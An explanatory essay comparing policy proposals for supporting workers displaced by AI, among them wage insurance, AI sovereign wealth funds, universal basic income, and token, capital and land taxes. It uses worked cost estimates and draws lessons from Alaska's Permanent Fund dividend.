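Wage insurance, as Amodei describes it, pays people who take a lower-paying job the difference between their old salary and their new one. If someone loses a job that paid $60,000 and takes one that pays $45,000, the government adds $15,000. If the new employer offered only $40,000, the government would add $20,000, and the worker would still have $60,000.

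A supplement that pays the whole difference between a worker's old and new wages has a 100% taper below the old wage, like the Berkshire scale's, so employers could offer less at the taxpayer's expense. If the government paid half the difference, an offer $5,000 lower would cost the worker $2,500. The time limit and cap in Anthropic's version also help, because a worker who will soon have to live on the new wage has a reason to care how high it is.

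The United States has tried wage insurance, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance program, for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The insurance paid half the gap between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. According to Anthropic's summary, the insurance reduced the time people spent without a job and raised employment. It paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax.

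This study is better evidence about displaced workers than any of the cash trials, since everyone in it had lost a job for reasons outside their control. But the participants were about 50 and were looking for work when other employers were hiring. The program was also too small to show how employers would respond to a national one. Anthropic calls the evidence from similar schemes in Canada and Germany "less encouraging". Despite the good results, Congress let the American program's authority lapse in 2022.

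Wage insurance also can't help people who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure. That includes new graduates, who belong to the group with the clearest evidence so far of harm from AI. Amodei's company has committed $200 million to research on policies of this kind, including large trials. This research could show whether another design works better for new graduates.

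### Shares in place of cash

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants people to own part of the AI economy. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman told The Atlantic in May that fixed cash payments alone would no longer be enough. He prefers a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", meaning a personal share of the computing capacity that runs AI. If that share were a fixed amount of computing, it would lose value as chips improved and companies built more of them, whereas a fixed percentage of total capacity would grow with the industry.

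The fund is the more developed idea. OpenAI proposed it in an April policy paper, and The Decoder reports that it would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the broader economy. Citizens could receive the returns directly, regardless of their starting wealth. OpenAI calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page about the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

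The first shares might come from OpenAI. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks to give the US government 5% of its shares. A Euronews report carried in Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion and adds that Altman wants Anthropic, Google and Meta to give 5% as well. President Trump confirmed the talks but not a deal. Congress would probably have to approve a deal, according to Сизов's *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (2026).

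Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns shares in an industry has a reason to regulate it lightly, because strict rules could lower the value of those shares. Voters who receive a dividend from the shares would have the same reason to favor light regulation.

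Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control over AI companies as well as income from them. In June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations. The fund would initially pay out about 5% of its value each year.

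Elon Musk has made the most generous and least detailed proposal. Knight quotes him predicting that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years and that there will be "universal high income", so people have "no need to save money". Musk does not specify how much people would receive, what tax would fund it or who would own the machines. Even if AI made most goods very cheap, people without wages would still need some claim on what the machines produced, and land would stay scarce.

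| Proposal | Is a job required? | Taper | Who pays | What could reduce the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance (Amodei, Anthropic) | Yes, after losing another | 100% below the old wage in Amodei's version | Taxpayers | A cap and a time limit |
| Monthly relief at about 10% unemployment (Anthropic) | No, but new entrants must have searched for work | Not set | Taxpayers, or borrowing | A recovery, or an ordinary vote |
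| Long-term support (Amodei) | No | None if it is a UBI | AI companies, or people with capital gains | An ordinary vote |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | No | None | Shareholders who donate stock | Poor returns, or new payout rules |
| AI sovereign wealth fund (Sanders) | No | None | Shareholders of the largest AI companies | Poor returns, or new payout rules |
| Universal high income (Musk) | No | None | Not specified | Not specified |

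Most of the proposals for a lasting payment drop the work requirement that made wage supplements acceptable to Congress in the 1970s. Because people would not need a job to qualify, employers could not use the payment to hold down their pay.

European governments have been vaguer. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times that people in government were talking about a basic income for workers whose industries AI might eliminate. In Germany, Chancellor Merz has conceded that the idea deserves serious consideration, but neither statement committed a government to paying anything.

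### What $1,000 a month would cost the United States

The United States has about 342 million residents. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost:

342 million × $12,000 = $4.1 trillion a year

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payment would use nearly four-fifths of its revenue. The government already spends more than it collects, and most of its existing spending, such as pensions, health care and defense, would still need funding. Restricting the payment to adults would cut the cost by roughly a fifth.

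At present the government could recover much of this from the recipients. Under a negative income tax with the same guarantee and a 50% taper, an adult who earned $24,000 or more would receive nothing, and most full-time workers earn more than that. But the saving depends on people having earnings. If AI took most jobs, more people would receive the full amount and fewer would pay any of it back, and if no one had earnings, a negative income tax would cost as much as a UBI.

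The public funds now under discussion would raise far less. Sanders's office values a 50% stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies a total value of $14 trillion. The table applies his 5% payout to stakes of different sizes.

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $102 |
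| 50% of those companies, as Sanders proposes | $7 trillion | $1,023 |
| A fund that could pay $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $12,000 |

The last fund would have to be worth almost six times as much as all the companies in the bill combined. That is possible if AI takes over most production, because the companies that own the AI could then be worth many times what they are today. A stake in them works partly as insurance, since it pays most in the scenarios where people are most likely to have lost their wages.

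The insurance has gaps, however. If AI companies lost value, the dividend would shrink and the public would bear part of the loss, although Sanders's office says the losses would fall on the companies and not the federal government. Share prices can also fall during a slump in which many people lose their jobs. A company that reinvests its income or makes a loss pays its shareholders no dividends. Fortune (2026) noted in January that most companies focused only on building AI models were losing money, so a fund that held their shares might have to sell some each year to pay people.

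### Taxes that don't depend on wages

A government that loses wage tax revenue has to find the money somewhere else. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes income from labor more heavily than income from capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government taxes workers' income at 30% and owners' income at 15%. It collects 18 plus 6, or 24. AI then raises production to 120 but cuts the workers' share to a fifth. The government now collects 7.2 from workers and 14.4 from owners, or 21.6. The economy has grown by 20%, but the government has less money to support more people. Production would have to rise by a third, to about 133, for revenue to stay at 24.

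The obvious source of funding is a tax on capital or AI, but the choice of tax makes a large difference. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the options in a simple model. In the model, production requires physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and instructions for using it, which can come from people or AI. While some essential tasks still need people, human work remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become abundant and machines become the bottleneck, so nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

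The table shows how each policy affects income inequality in the model if the government pays out the proceeds equally.

| Policy | While some tasks still need people | Once AI can do every essential task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Lower | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad or hide its value |
| Tax on the use of AI (token tax) | Lower at first, with no lasting effect | No lasting effect | AI software's share of income shrinks toward zero |
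| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower | It usually takes a larger share of poor people's income |
| Equal public shares in capital | Lower | Lower | People must not be able to sell or accumulate them |

Growiec and colleagues favor equal shares in capital, or a UBI that is funded by a capital tax and grows with capital income. A fixed UBI would soon fall behind a fast-growing economy, and they expect the owners of capital to lobby for smaller increases. Shares would grow without a new vote, but only people who kept them would benefit. Anthropic's investment accounts would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, so those who lost their jobs first could have the least left if the job losses became permanent.

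Token taxes attracted the most political interest in 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) includes several proposals in its list. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token; Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge, with the proceeds set aside for displaced workers; and Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. A 3% levy could pay for the $4.1 trillion UBI by itself only if sales reached about $137 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Levies of this size might fund retraining or wage insurance, but not an income guarantee.

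A charge per token also has practical problems. Wossnig reports the objections of Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge that was reasonable one year could be ruinous the next. A percentage of revenue, as Weinberg and Amodei suggest, avoids both problems. Friedman's last objection, that a tax only on American providers would favor foreign ones, applies to either kind of charge.

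Governments could also charge for machines before anyone builds them. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits, and pay the revenue to citizens. This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay before they could operate. It would work only if the countries that can make chips agreed to the cap.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) would instead charge firms more when machines replace people and less when firms retrain staff or create new kinds of jobs. This resembles the tax that closed the gap in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. But the tax office would need to estimate how much of each task's value came from a worker and how much from software, and firms would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

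The poor rate, which funded the Old Poor Law, was easier to collect because nobody could move land out of the parish to avoid it. Growiec and colleagues see the same advantage in taxing land today, and data centers need land. But land earns too little in today's economies for a land tax to replace taxes on wages.

### When the profits are abroad

The United States could try to tax OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at home, but Britain and Germany would mostly be buying AI from them. Suppose a British firm replaces its accountants with an American AI service and pays £1 million a year for it. Britain loses the tax on the accountants' wages. The firm can deduct the fee as a business cost, so it pays no corporation tax on that money, and the American company may record its profit outside Britain.

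Wossnig simulates this situation for Britain. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or tokens largely miss the income that goes to the foreign owner of the AI. A tax on the revenue a company earns from customers in the country, wherever it records its profit, reaches that income. So does a withholding tax, which takes part of the fee as it leaves the country. A 10% withholding tax would collect £100,000 from the British firm's payment, though the American company might raise its price to recover some of it.

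In Wossnig's main simulations, the AI owner's income stays at about an eighth of the economy's output. If AI companies gained more power over prices and took over whole jobs, that share could double to a quarter or, in an extreme case, approach half. Foreign owners would also gradually buy up about 70% of the country's other capital, even in the milder case. If the country owns the AI, the problem is instead inequality among its own citizens, which taxes on wealth reduce most effectively. In the model, they lower the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from about 0.63 to about 0.15. No real country is close to that equal, so the model's ranking of the taxes is more reliable than its figures.

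Wossnig expects the owners of AI models to earn lasting profits by charging for them, while Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income disappears, leaving those profits to the owners of chips and robots. Who is right probably depends on competition. Prices should fall toward the cost of running the hardware if many companies and free models offer similar abilities, but if a few companies stay ahead, they can charge more than that for a long time. A government that can't tell which will happen has a reason to tax capital broadly, or to hold shares in many kinds of company, as OpenAI's version of the fund would.

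A country that taxes capital heavily on its own also risks driving it away. International agreement would help most, but Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. Moving its headquarters would then not reduce what a company owed unless it also gave up customers there.

### Alaska's fund and its yearly dividend

Supporters of an AI fund often point to Alaska, which invested a share of its oil revenue and now pays the public from the returns. Gooya News reports that OpenAI's idea borrows from this dividend, and Syed and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own fund.

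Alaskans approved the Permanent Fund in 1976, when oil from Prudhoe Bay was about to make the state rich. The constitution requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income in the fund, which invests the money around the world. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary vote, but it can't spend the principal unless voters change the constitution. From 1982 the state used part of those earnings to pay every eligible resident the same amount, under a formula based on the fund's average income over five years.

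Nearly every household in Alaska gets the dividend, so almost any voter would notice a cut. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, so residents don't pay for the dividend through one. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. For more than thirty years, governors and legislators followed the formula for setting the dividend.

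That ended after oil prices fell in 2014 and left the state with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,000 to $1,022. Opponents sued, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that the formula did not guarantee the payment and that the dividend had to compete for money in each year's budget, like schools or roads.

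A 2018 law allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's value each year for both the dividend and public services, but did not set the split, which legislators have argued about ever since. A larger dividend means less for services, unless the state spends its savings or brings back an income tax. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but after adjusting for inflation it was worth more than three times as much as the 2025 payment.

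So the constitution protected the fund much better than it protected the payment. Sanders's fund could face the same conflict. It would start with a cash dividend, but his office expects that it could later help guarantee health care, education and housing. Spending on those would leave less of the fund's returns for the dividend, at a time when many recipients might have no wages.
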